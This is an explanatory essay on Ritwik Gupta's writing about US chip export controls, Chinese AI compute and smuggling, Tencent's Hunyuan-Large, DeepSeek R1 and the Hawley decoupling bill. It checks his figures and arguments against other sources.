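# Ritwik Gupta on US–China AI competition, chip export controls and Chinese open models

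## Who is Ritwik Gupta, and what do the US chip controls restrict?

Ritwik Gupta is a computer vision researcher who also writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, mostly with Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of that writing concerns the American attempt to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricts the tools for making such chips. These export controls rest on the assumption that a country without the best chips cannot build the best AI. In 2023, Gupta and Reddie largely shared that assumption and wanted better-designed controls. By November 2024, they and Leah Walker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab were calling controls centred on hardware futile.

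### Career and main texts

The University of Maryland's staff page, *Ritwik Gupta*, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 2017 and a doctorate from Berkeley in 2025. Gupta previously led a Carnegie Mellon laboratory on AI for disaster response and worked on machine learning for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Gupta's research deals with images from chaotic settings, and responders have used it to assess building damage after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria.

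Gupta also worked for the US government during the doctorate. The September 2023 author note to Gupta and Reddie (2023), *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, lists Gupta as Deputy Technical Director for Autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. SatSummit's *Ritwik Gupta*, a conference biography from May 2024, lists the same title and a secondment to the Justice Department as an adviser on AI. Lawfare's *Ritwik Gupta*, an undated author page from the doctoral years, lists the Pentagon title without "Deputy" and places the advisory work at the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department.

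Not all of these roles are current. The Maryland page lists an assistant professorship from July 2026 and neither government job. The Defense Innovation Unit job lasted at least into early 2026, since it still appeared on a January 2026 copy of Gupta's own website, *Ritwik Gupta*, and in a staff directory, The Org's *Ritwik Gupta*, in February 2026. The directory listed the FBI work as a past role, so that job had probably ended by then. Gupta's contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Ritwik Gupta*, carries a disclaimer that Gupta's views are not the official position of the Defense Department or the United States.

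Six texts matter most here.

- September 2023: Gupta and Reddie, in their article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, asked for chip limits fitted to particular kinds of AI work.
- May 2024: Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a model on Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset of 608 images that labels radars and missile launchers on American and allied warships, to see what it could do.
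- September 2024: Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argued that regulators look too much at the size of models and too little at data.
- November 2024: Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, used the published code of the Chinese company Tencent to argue that Chinese laboratories were getting around the controls.
- February 2025: an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, appeared weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.
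- January 2026: "The LLM Mirage" took its title from Gupta and Reddie's name for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it.

### Compute, open weights and the need for linked chips

Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train or run an AI model. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta and colleagues distinguish two measures of it. FLOPs are the total floating-point operations (calculations such as 3.5 × 7.1) in a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, are the operations a chip performs each second. Chip controls limit speed, which is a property of the chip. Some laws on models limit total operations instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

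Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer publishes the training data and code. Most developers withhold the training data. In their paper on Zhousidun, Gupta and colleagues note that Meta did so with Llama and Google with Gemma, and name the Allen Institute's OLMo as a rare exception. The distinction between weights and chips matters for export policy because weights are a file that can cross a border in minutes, while advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can make.

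Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes a great many of those chips. *Data-Centric AI Governance* cites an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip when the controls began, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 would need more than 2,200 years to do the training, and the cluster of 16,000 A100s that Meta was building in 2023 would need about 51 days. Real training runs would take longer because chips run well below their peak speed.

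Memory is the other constraint. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 200 gigabytes, while the common version of the H100, the A100's successor, holds 80. Training requires even more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections they compute at each step. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues describe how slow links between chips delay training, because processors sit idle waiting for data. Nvidia's data-centre chips can reduce this delay by reading one another's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia's software blocks on its gaming cards.

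A regulator who wants to hinder the training of large models can target how fast each chip calculates or how fast chips exchange data, and the first US rule targeted both.

### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule that added high-performance chips to the list of controlled goods as entry 3A090 and computers containing them as entry 4A090. This rule set the thresholds that Gupta and Reddie mistakenly credit to that year's CHIPS and Science Act. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, to speed up military decisions and to watch its citizens. Exporters needed a licence to send these goods to China, and officials would review most applications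 under a "presumption of denial".

The entry almost certainly required a licence only for chips that met both a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a processing limit of 4,800. Gupta and Reddie instead join the two with "or", which would mean that a chip meeting either one needed a licence. The law firm Arent Fox, in its *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), described the entry as "limited to" chips with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise describes the processing limit as applying "alongside" the link speed in its guide *Where the Chips Fall*. A lower-tier entry in the same rule did cover chips that met either a processing test or a link test of 150 gigabytes per second, according to *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a summary from Lawrence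 Berkeley National Laboratory.

Nvidia's response shows that a chip needed a licence only if it met both the processing and link-speed tests. Nvidia made the A800 for China. It calculates as fast as the A100 but has links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and those slower links were enough to avoid the licence requirement. Nvidia did the same with the H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, had links of 300 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS.

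Gupta and Reddie's figure for the processing limit, 4,800 trillion operations per second, needs correcting too. The 2022 measure multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, which the law firm Baker McKenzie shortens to "bits x TOPS". The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers and gets the same score, since 312 × 16 is also 4,992. A limit of 4,800 trillion operations per second would have been far above the A100's speed, but a limit of 4,800 on the actual measure was just below its score, which supports Gupta and Reddie's remark that the thresholds matched that chip almost exactly.

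### The October 2023 revision and the gaming card

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole that had exempted the A800. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a second rule with nearly the same name, took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped link speed as a test. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through neighbouring countries. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

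The rules replaced link speed with performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the aim was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a big one. CSIS describes the processing limit as falling from 4,800 to 1,600, but this simplifies a two-part test. A chip scoring 4,800 or more was still controlled whatever its size, and a chip scoring at least 1,600 was controlled if its performance density was high enough.

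The rule also gave the score a name and a formula, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula adds up the result across all the chip's processing units.

*Whack-a-Chip* uses the RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sells to gamers, as an example. Nvidia's specifications list 330.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 330.3 × 16 = 5,284.8, above 4,800. That score is correct, but the paper's footnote mislabels 330.3 as MacTOPS. Nvidia's figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the MacTOPS value is half of it, 165.15. The formula doubles MacTOPS, so it returns 5,284.8 for 165.15 but would return about 10,570 for 330.3.

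The 2023 rule exempted some high-end gaming chips, but not those scoring 4,800 or more, so the RTX 4090 needed a licence for export to China. At 16 bits, that limit is 300 trillion operations per second. A card a little over 9 percent slower than the 4090 would fall below it, and Nvidia made one, the RTX 4090D.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing score | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
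|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | Far below 600 | 5,284.8 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | Far below 600 | Under 4,800 | No | No |

Nvidia also designed the H20, a data-centre chip, to stay below the 2023 thresholds. It calculates more slowly than the H100 but has more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with the usual 80. *Whack-a-Chip* centres its argument on the H20.

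### Changes from 2024 to November 2026

In December 2024 the Biden administration banned sales to China of HBM2E and newer generations of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

The administration's last large step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of certain models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The formal rescission came only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many accounts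 treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule.

Meanwhile, US policy on individual chips went back and forth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, then reversed that decision in July. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Nvidia still could not sell its newest designs to China.

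*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on curbing chip trafficking, points out that the government does not learn from any of these rules where a chip is after the sale. It describes an October 2026 indictment over more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors allege that a California businessman sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The chips in the servers included the RTX 4090.

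Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in another country. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule against this. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The filing came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that Huang had faced scrutiny over ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

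The rule took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or roughly 2,400 A100s. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres that already served companies from the embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence to continue doing so.

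## Do chip export controls hold back Chinese AI?

Export controls leave Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals, although smugglers evade the rules and engineers can do a lot with the weaker chips that stay legal. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues concluded from this smuggling and engineering that controls centred on hardware were futile. They show that some chips get past the controls, and they make a fair case that developers can work around the rules, but they don't show that the controls do no good. Their main example of a workaround, a Tencent model supposedly trained on legal chips, is also weaker evidence than it seems.

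### The "moat" of 2023

A year earlier, Gupta and Reddie had more faith in controls. They compared China's talent and resources to fuel and American chips to engines, and argued that withholding the chips gave the United States a "moat" that China would struggle to cross in the near term. They doubted that Chinese investment in advanced AI chips would pay off in less than a decade. They complained, however, that the October 2022 thresholds had gaps.

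Gupta and Reddie illustrated this with the WSE-2, a chip from the American company Cerebras. Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from a whole wafer. According to the article, the WSE-2 has 123 times as many cores as an A100 and 40 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, compared with the A100's 40 megabytes. A model that fits on the wafer doesn't need to exchange data with other chips, so a limit on link speed barely affects it. They thought the WSE-2 was especially useful for convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition and do many calculations on each piece of data they fetch.

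The example works only if a chip had to meet both of the 2022 tests to need a licence. Gupta and Reddie wrote that meeting either test was enough, but in that case a chip with 123 times the A100's cores would almost certainly have needed a licence for its processing power alone.

The October 2023 revision did part of what Gupta and Reddie had asked by covering wafer-sized chips, but Nvidia designed the H20 and the RTX 4090D to comply with the new limits. By November 2024, Gupta and colleagues no longer thought better thresholds would solve the problem. They argued that even if the limits covered every chip, China would still have its stockpiles, its illegal suppliers and Huawei's own chips.

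### How Tencent's model saves compute and memory

Tencent published the weights and some of the code of its language model Hunyuan-Large on 5 November 2024. In Tencent's own tests, the model scored 88.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, against 85.2 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues wrote that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s and explained how several techniques could make up for a weaker chip.

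The most important is the mixture-of-experts design. Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters, but it divides many of them among specialised sub-networks and sends each word or word fragment through only a few. About 52 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs roughly as much calculation per word as an ordinary model of that size, though it still needs enough memory for all 389 billion.

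Tencent's code also uses bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits instead of the older standard of 32. It covers the same range of numbers as the 32-bit format but records them less precisely. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding that mixing the two formats can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100.

Even so, the model is far too big for one chip. In a common training setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for the correction to it and twelve for the records that the training algorithm keeps. For Hunyuan-Large that comes to about 6.2 terabytes. The code uses DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, to give each chip a slice of this data. At 96 gigabytes per chip, the data alone would fill 65 H20s. The H20's larger memory is an advantage here, because the same data would fill 78 of the usual 80-gigabyte H100s.

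The H20 also has fast links, which the 2023 rule no longer limited. They run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the A800's.

### Which chips did Tencent use?

Gupta and colleagues asked how much an outsider could learn about Tencent's hardware from the code alone. They ruled out chips in three steps:

- The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD.
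- It uses bfloat16, which Nvidia's chips have supported only since the generation that includes the A100.
- It lets chips read one another's memory directly, which rules out Nvidia's gaming cards.

This leaves a few recent data-centre chips, including the H20 and the banned A100 and H100. The authors acknowledge that the code cannot narrow the list further. To identify the H20, they rely on Tencent's README (the introductory document that comes with the code), which they say "explicitly states" that the company trained the model on H20s.

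The README does not appear to say that. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, holds a copy from the week after the release. That copy says that fine-tuning all the parameters takes at least 32 H20s and that running the model at 16 bits takes 16 "H800 or H20" chips. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model. The README does not name the chips Tencent used for pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the compute and in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Tencent last changed the repository on 7 November, so an earlier version may have read differently.

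The script that Gupta and colleagues analysed also looks like a tool for fine-tuning. According to its instructions, users load an already trained model and supply example conversations as data. Tencent describes the release as a way for other developers to fine-tune the model. The settings in the script may match those Tencent used for pre-training, but they cannot show that Tencent pre-trained anything on H20s.

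Tencent could legally buy faster chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800s and H800s sold to Chinese companies before the 2023 rule banned them, and lists Tencent among the buyers. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100. If Tencent pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H800s, the model would be evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly designed, and much weaker evidence that clever software can replace good chips.

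### How weak is the H20?

Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. Their source is Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, an article about a single result in Geekbench, a general test of graphics processors. The same article lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a much better guide to how fast it can train a model.

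The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion for the H200, but that figure assumes a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping some of the calculations. The two chips have the same processor but different memory, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
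|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| Geekbench score | 248,992 | 352,212 | 71% |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The three-quarters figure cannot be right for training, given the export rule. An H100 has a total processing performance of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, while the H20 scores 2,368. A chip three-quarters as fast as an H100 would score about 11,900, more than double the limit of 4,800, and Nvidia could not have sold it to China without a licence.

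It takes nearly seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100. Mujtaba puts the H20's price at about $12,000, and Gupta and Reddie's 2023 article puts the H100's at $30,000 or more. At those prices, a Chinese company would spend about $80,000 on H20s to get the training speed of one $30,000 H100. It would also need more electricity and have to coordinate many more chips. A rich company could do this, but the controls would have made its training much more expensive.

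The H20 is much better at inference (running a finished model). Inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that one of Nvidia's chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. A threshold based on calculation speed therefore did little to stop Chinese companies from running models for users, and *Whack-a-Chip*'s argument would have been stronger if it had included this point.

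### How many banned chips reach China?

The evidence for leaks is stronger. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent openly named A100s in the documents for an image generator in May 2024. A team that had earlier presented a video-game generator as Tencent's work also reported using eight H100s. The A100s are weak evidence, because Chinese companies could buy them freely until October 2022. The H100s are harder to explain, though renting them abroad would have been legal then. The paper lists stockpiling, grey-market purchases and cloud rental as the main ways Chinese companies get restricted chips.

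None of this shows how large the leaks are. Later researchers have tried to measure them:

- The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, announced an estimate in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024.
- The research group Epoch AI put the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China.
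- In September 2026 Epoch AI compared customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H20 is about 0.15 H100-equivalents. CSIS projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were H20s, they would amount to about 284,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggling. Smuggled chips have therefore probably added more to China's training capacity than the H20 has, which makes poor enforcement a bigger problem than the H20 loophole.

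### Does having less compute slow China down?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, answered the claim that export controls are futile in a January 2025 interview, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025). DeepSeek had by then released a strong model built with relatively little compute. Brundage agreed that DeepSeek had become efficient partly because it was short of chips, but pointed out that it would still rather have more of them, so the shortage was not an advantage.

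Suppose American companies have ten units of compute and Chinese companies have one. If a new technique makes every chip three times as useful, the Americans have the equivalent of thirty units and the Chinese three. Both can do more, but the ratio is still ten to one. Most of the techniques in *Whack-a-Chip* are available to everyone. *Whack-a-Chip* describes bfloat16 as the standard format for this kind of training, and DeepSpeed comes from Microsoft. Chinese companies gain on their rivals only if they find techniques first, keep them secret or make better use of them.

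Gupta and colleagues also compare Chinese companies to American university laboratories, which use clever optimisations because they cannot afford the best chips. This comparison seems to me to weaken their argument, because university laboratories do impressive work with few chips but do not train the frontier models.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Brundage quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. An Asia Society commentary reports that Chinese AI executives call computing power the one bottleneck to competing globally. It gives the example of Zhipu, which had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20 percent of their earlier daily level because its servers could not keep up. The cap is stronger evidence of a shortage than the executives' statements, because executives who want to buy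 chips have a reason to complain about the ban, while a company with spare compute has little reason to turn customers away.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips, so the true share is higher. Chinese factories have not made enough chips to close the gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

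Some critics argue that controls will backfire in the long run by pushing China to make its own chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes this case and calls controls "at best a short-term palliative". The Asia Society commentary replies that China has been spending heavily on self-sufficiency since 2014, long before the controls. It also argues that leaks are a reason to enforce the rules better, for example by checking where exported chips end up.

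Better enforcement could make a large difference, though for how long depends on Chinese factories. The research firm Rhodium Group modelled two American policies in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. Under the stricter one, the United States would stop smuggling, restrict remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium estimates that this would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times China's total to 12 times. Under the looser one, Chinese companies would rent American compute through large American cloud providers. By 2030 the American lead would be:

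| Growth of Chinese chip production | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would more than triple the lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but add much less if it grows quickly. Rhodium expects the actual policy to fall between the two. These are projections of compute, not of model quality.

Whether a lead of that size matters depends on what the controls are for. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues, much as Gupta does, that a policy built around hardware no longer suits AI, but it accepts that controls limit Chinese compute. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to train a frontier model, not as many as America has in total. CSIS thinks China could probably already assemble a cluster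 of 100,000 chips, but expects this approach to stop working if a single model comes to require millions.

Controls therefore have a good chance of slowing China in a contest to build the largest models or serve the most users, but they are unlikely to deny it capabilities that need only modest compute. Many military uses need no more than that, including recognizing radars on warships, which Gupta and colleagues tested with 608 images.

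## What do DeepSeek and other Chinese open models mean for the United States?

Chinese open-weight models give American companies capable software at low cost and let American researchers learn how Chinese laboratories work. They also carry security risks. The best of them is about three months ahead of the best American model that anyone can download. Gupta and Reddie argued for openness in February 2025, when they opposed a Senate bill to cut nearly all AI ties with China. They were right that the bill was far too broad, although two of the figures they used against it don't support their conclusions. They did not discuss dangers in the models themselves, which have since become a central argument for restricting the models.

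### DeepSeek R1 and the "wake-up call"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In their Lawfare article *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) called R1 a "sobering wake-up call" for an American industry that had been spending heavily on compute to stay ahead. They judged it on a par with OpenAI's o1, despite DeepSeek's limited budget. Both are reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering a question to try several approaches and refine the result.

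Later measurements support the comparison with o1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long before each open release a closed model had reached the same score. For R1, the gap was 130 days. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 that many days earlier, on 12 September 2024, so this was the version DeepSeek had matched.

Gupta and Reddie left two disputes open. DeepSeek said it had used inferior chips and a fraction of OpenAI's budget, but the US government was reportedly investigating whether it had better hardware than it claimed. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to reach R1's performance. If either suspicion is correct, R1 is weaker evidence that a company with few chips can catch up on its own.

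They also called R1 open source, even though they define open source as code that lets anyone train a model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its methods, but not the training code or data. This is normal for the industry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

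Gupta also discussed DeepSeek on the podcast Age of AI, in the episode *How to Make Sense of DeepSeek with Ritwik Gupta*. In the show notes, hosts Mema, Lamont and Young Diogenes list the topics as DeepSeek's meaning for the industry, policy responses to it, competition with China and President Trump's Stargate initiative. The notes don't include the answers, so the Lawfare article is the better guide to Gupta's views.

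### What would the Hawley bill have banned?

Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would have banned:

- importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, including models such as R1;
- exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China;
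- doing AI research in China, or with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies;
- investing in some Chinese companies that work on AI.

A person who deliberately broke the import or export ban could have gone to prison for up to 20 years, the maximum under existing export law. A company that broke the research ban could have faced a fine of $100 million.

Gupta and Reddie first objected to the bill's definition of AI, which ends with a catch-all for any "system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, collect data or interact with people. They concluded that this covers all software, and even a spreadsheet or an online shop would qualify. The bill is broader still than they pointed out, because it counts memory, hard drives and circuit boards made to run AI as AI technology. If nearly all software counts as AI, the import ban could apply to most computer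 parts made in China.

Their second objection was that American AI already contains Chinese code. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, and to vLLM, a tool for running language models efficiently. OpenMMLab, a Chinese organisation, created two image-understanding libraries that Americans use heavily, and is still their main maintainer. To obey the import ban, a company would have to find and remove all such code. Gupta and Reddie doubted that it could, because the government and industry still struggle to trace where software comes from, despite a 2021 requirement to list its components.

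The export ban would have caused a similar problem for Americans who publish code. Gupta and Reddie argued that if an American researcher posted code online and a Chinese company downloaded it, that would count as an export. The bill had no exception for published research, which a presidential directive from the 1980s had long protected. Large companies might be able to screen who downloads their code, but start-ups and universities would find that much harder.

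Gupta and Reddie exaggerated some of the bill's other effects. They described a blanket ban on AI investment in China, but the investment section covers only companies that also assist China's military-civil fusion strategy, help develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses. They also wrote that past collaborations would become "retroactively" problematic, but the bill contains no penalties for past work. They were right to fear for Microsoft's research laboratory in China, though for a different reason than they gave. The research section would have stopped American companies from doing any AI research in China.

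They asked whether Chinese students could still work in American laboratories. The text suggests that most could, because it bans research with Chinese citizens only when they work for or on behalf of a Chinese institution. That rule might well have applied to a student finishing a paper with a former university in China, as Gupta and Reddie note many doctoral students do.

They predicted that the bill would probably not pass without heavy changes. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. By July 2026 it had no amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and no co-sponsors or further action, according to AIP's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

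### Do Americans depend more on Chinese researchers than the reverse?

Gupta and Reddie report that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese AI papers have an American one. They infer that Americans seek out Chinese collaborators more often than Chinese researchers seek out American ones.

That conclusion does not follow, because both percentages are based on the same joint papers. If 190 joint papers make up 19 percent of American papers and 10 percent of Chinese papers, then the United States published 1,000 papers and China published 1,900. The percentages differ only because China published more, and who proposed the collaborations does not affect them.

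A third figure in the article, that joint papers are over 10 percent of all AI papers in top venues, must come from a different set of papers. The 190 joint papers in the example are only 7 percent of the two countries' combined 2,710, and including papers from the rest of the world would lower the share further.

The figures do support another argument against the bill. A ban on joint research would affect nearly one in five American papers but only one in ten Chinese papers.

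### MindSpore and the "60 percent" chip

Gupta and Reddie also warned that splitting the AI world along national lines would strengthen Huawei. Chinese engineers' improvements to PyTorch could help users of every kind of chip, but engineers who stop contributing to it may work instead on MindSpore, Huawei's rival library, which Huawei has tuned for its own Ascend chips. As evidence that this tuning had "paid off", Gupta and Reddie wrote that DeepSeek tested Huawei's Ascend 910C while training R1 and that the chip already had 60 percent of the H100's performance.

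That figure is for inference, or running models. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* calls the chip "not the best option for AI training", partly because it is unreliable over long runs. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* adds that DeepSeek trains its models on Nvidia chips. The number is also second-hand. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traces it to the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt, and XPU.pub says DeepSeek's original reports have since disappeared.

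The result doesn't show that MindSpore succeeded either. Tom's Hardware attributes the result to manual tuning and to DeepSeek's PyTorch code, which engineers can convert for Huawei's chips with little effort. If PyTorch already runs well on those chips, Chinese engineers have less reason to stop using it.

Huawei announced MindSpore in 2019, the year the United States put the company on the Entity List. This fits Gupta and Reddie's view that American restrictions encourage Chinese alternatives, but it also means that much of the split happened years before Hawley's bill. Keeping PyTorch open to Chinese engineers might slow the move to MindSpore, but Huawei would still want software that the United States could not take away.

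### What can the United States learn from open releases?

Openness also benefits Washington because the papers, code and weights that Chinese laboratories publish can reveal which chips a company uses, how it makes up for weak hardware and whether it is switching to Chinese chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues recommend that the United States study these releases continuously.

Their own study of Tencent's code shows how little this can prove, since the code alone was not enough to distinguish a legal H20 from a banned H100. Companies also choose what to reveal, and one that knows American analysts are reading its code can easily delete the name of a chip. The website for the video-game generator that the team had presented as Tencent's went offline, and the later paper named the H100s but no longer mentioned Tencent.

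Weights are harder to disguise, because anyone who has them can test the model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An American agency could learn a great deal from a test like this, but criminals can download the same model.

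### Can Washington control AI software?

Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the United States probably should not, and would not, control the spread of AI software, partly because the same software has civilian and military uses. Gupta had helped create a dataset for finding illegal fishing vessels in satellite radar images, and a model that can find them can also find warships. Restricting the military use would make the model less useful for civilian work.

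Their other reason was that controls on AI could fail in court, because, they wrote, a federal appeals court established in *Bernstein v. United States* that the First Amendment protects code as speech. This overstates the precedent. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit did rule for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code without a licence. The court withdrew the ruling later that year to rehear the case and never replaced it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that does not settle whether it protects model weights, or access to a model on a company's servers.

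The prediction that Washington would not control AI software soon looked doubtful. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued two months after the paper, included controls on the weights of some closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, but went further in June 2026.

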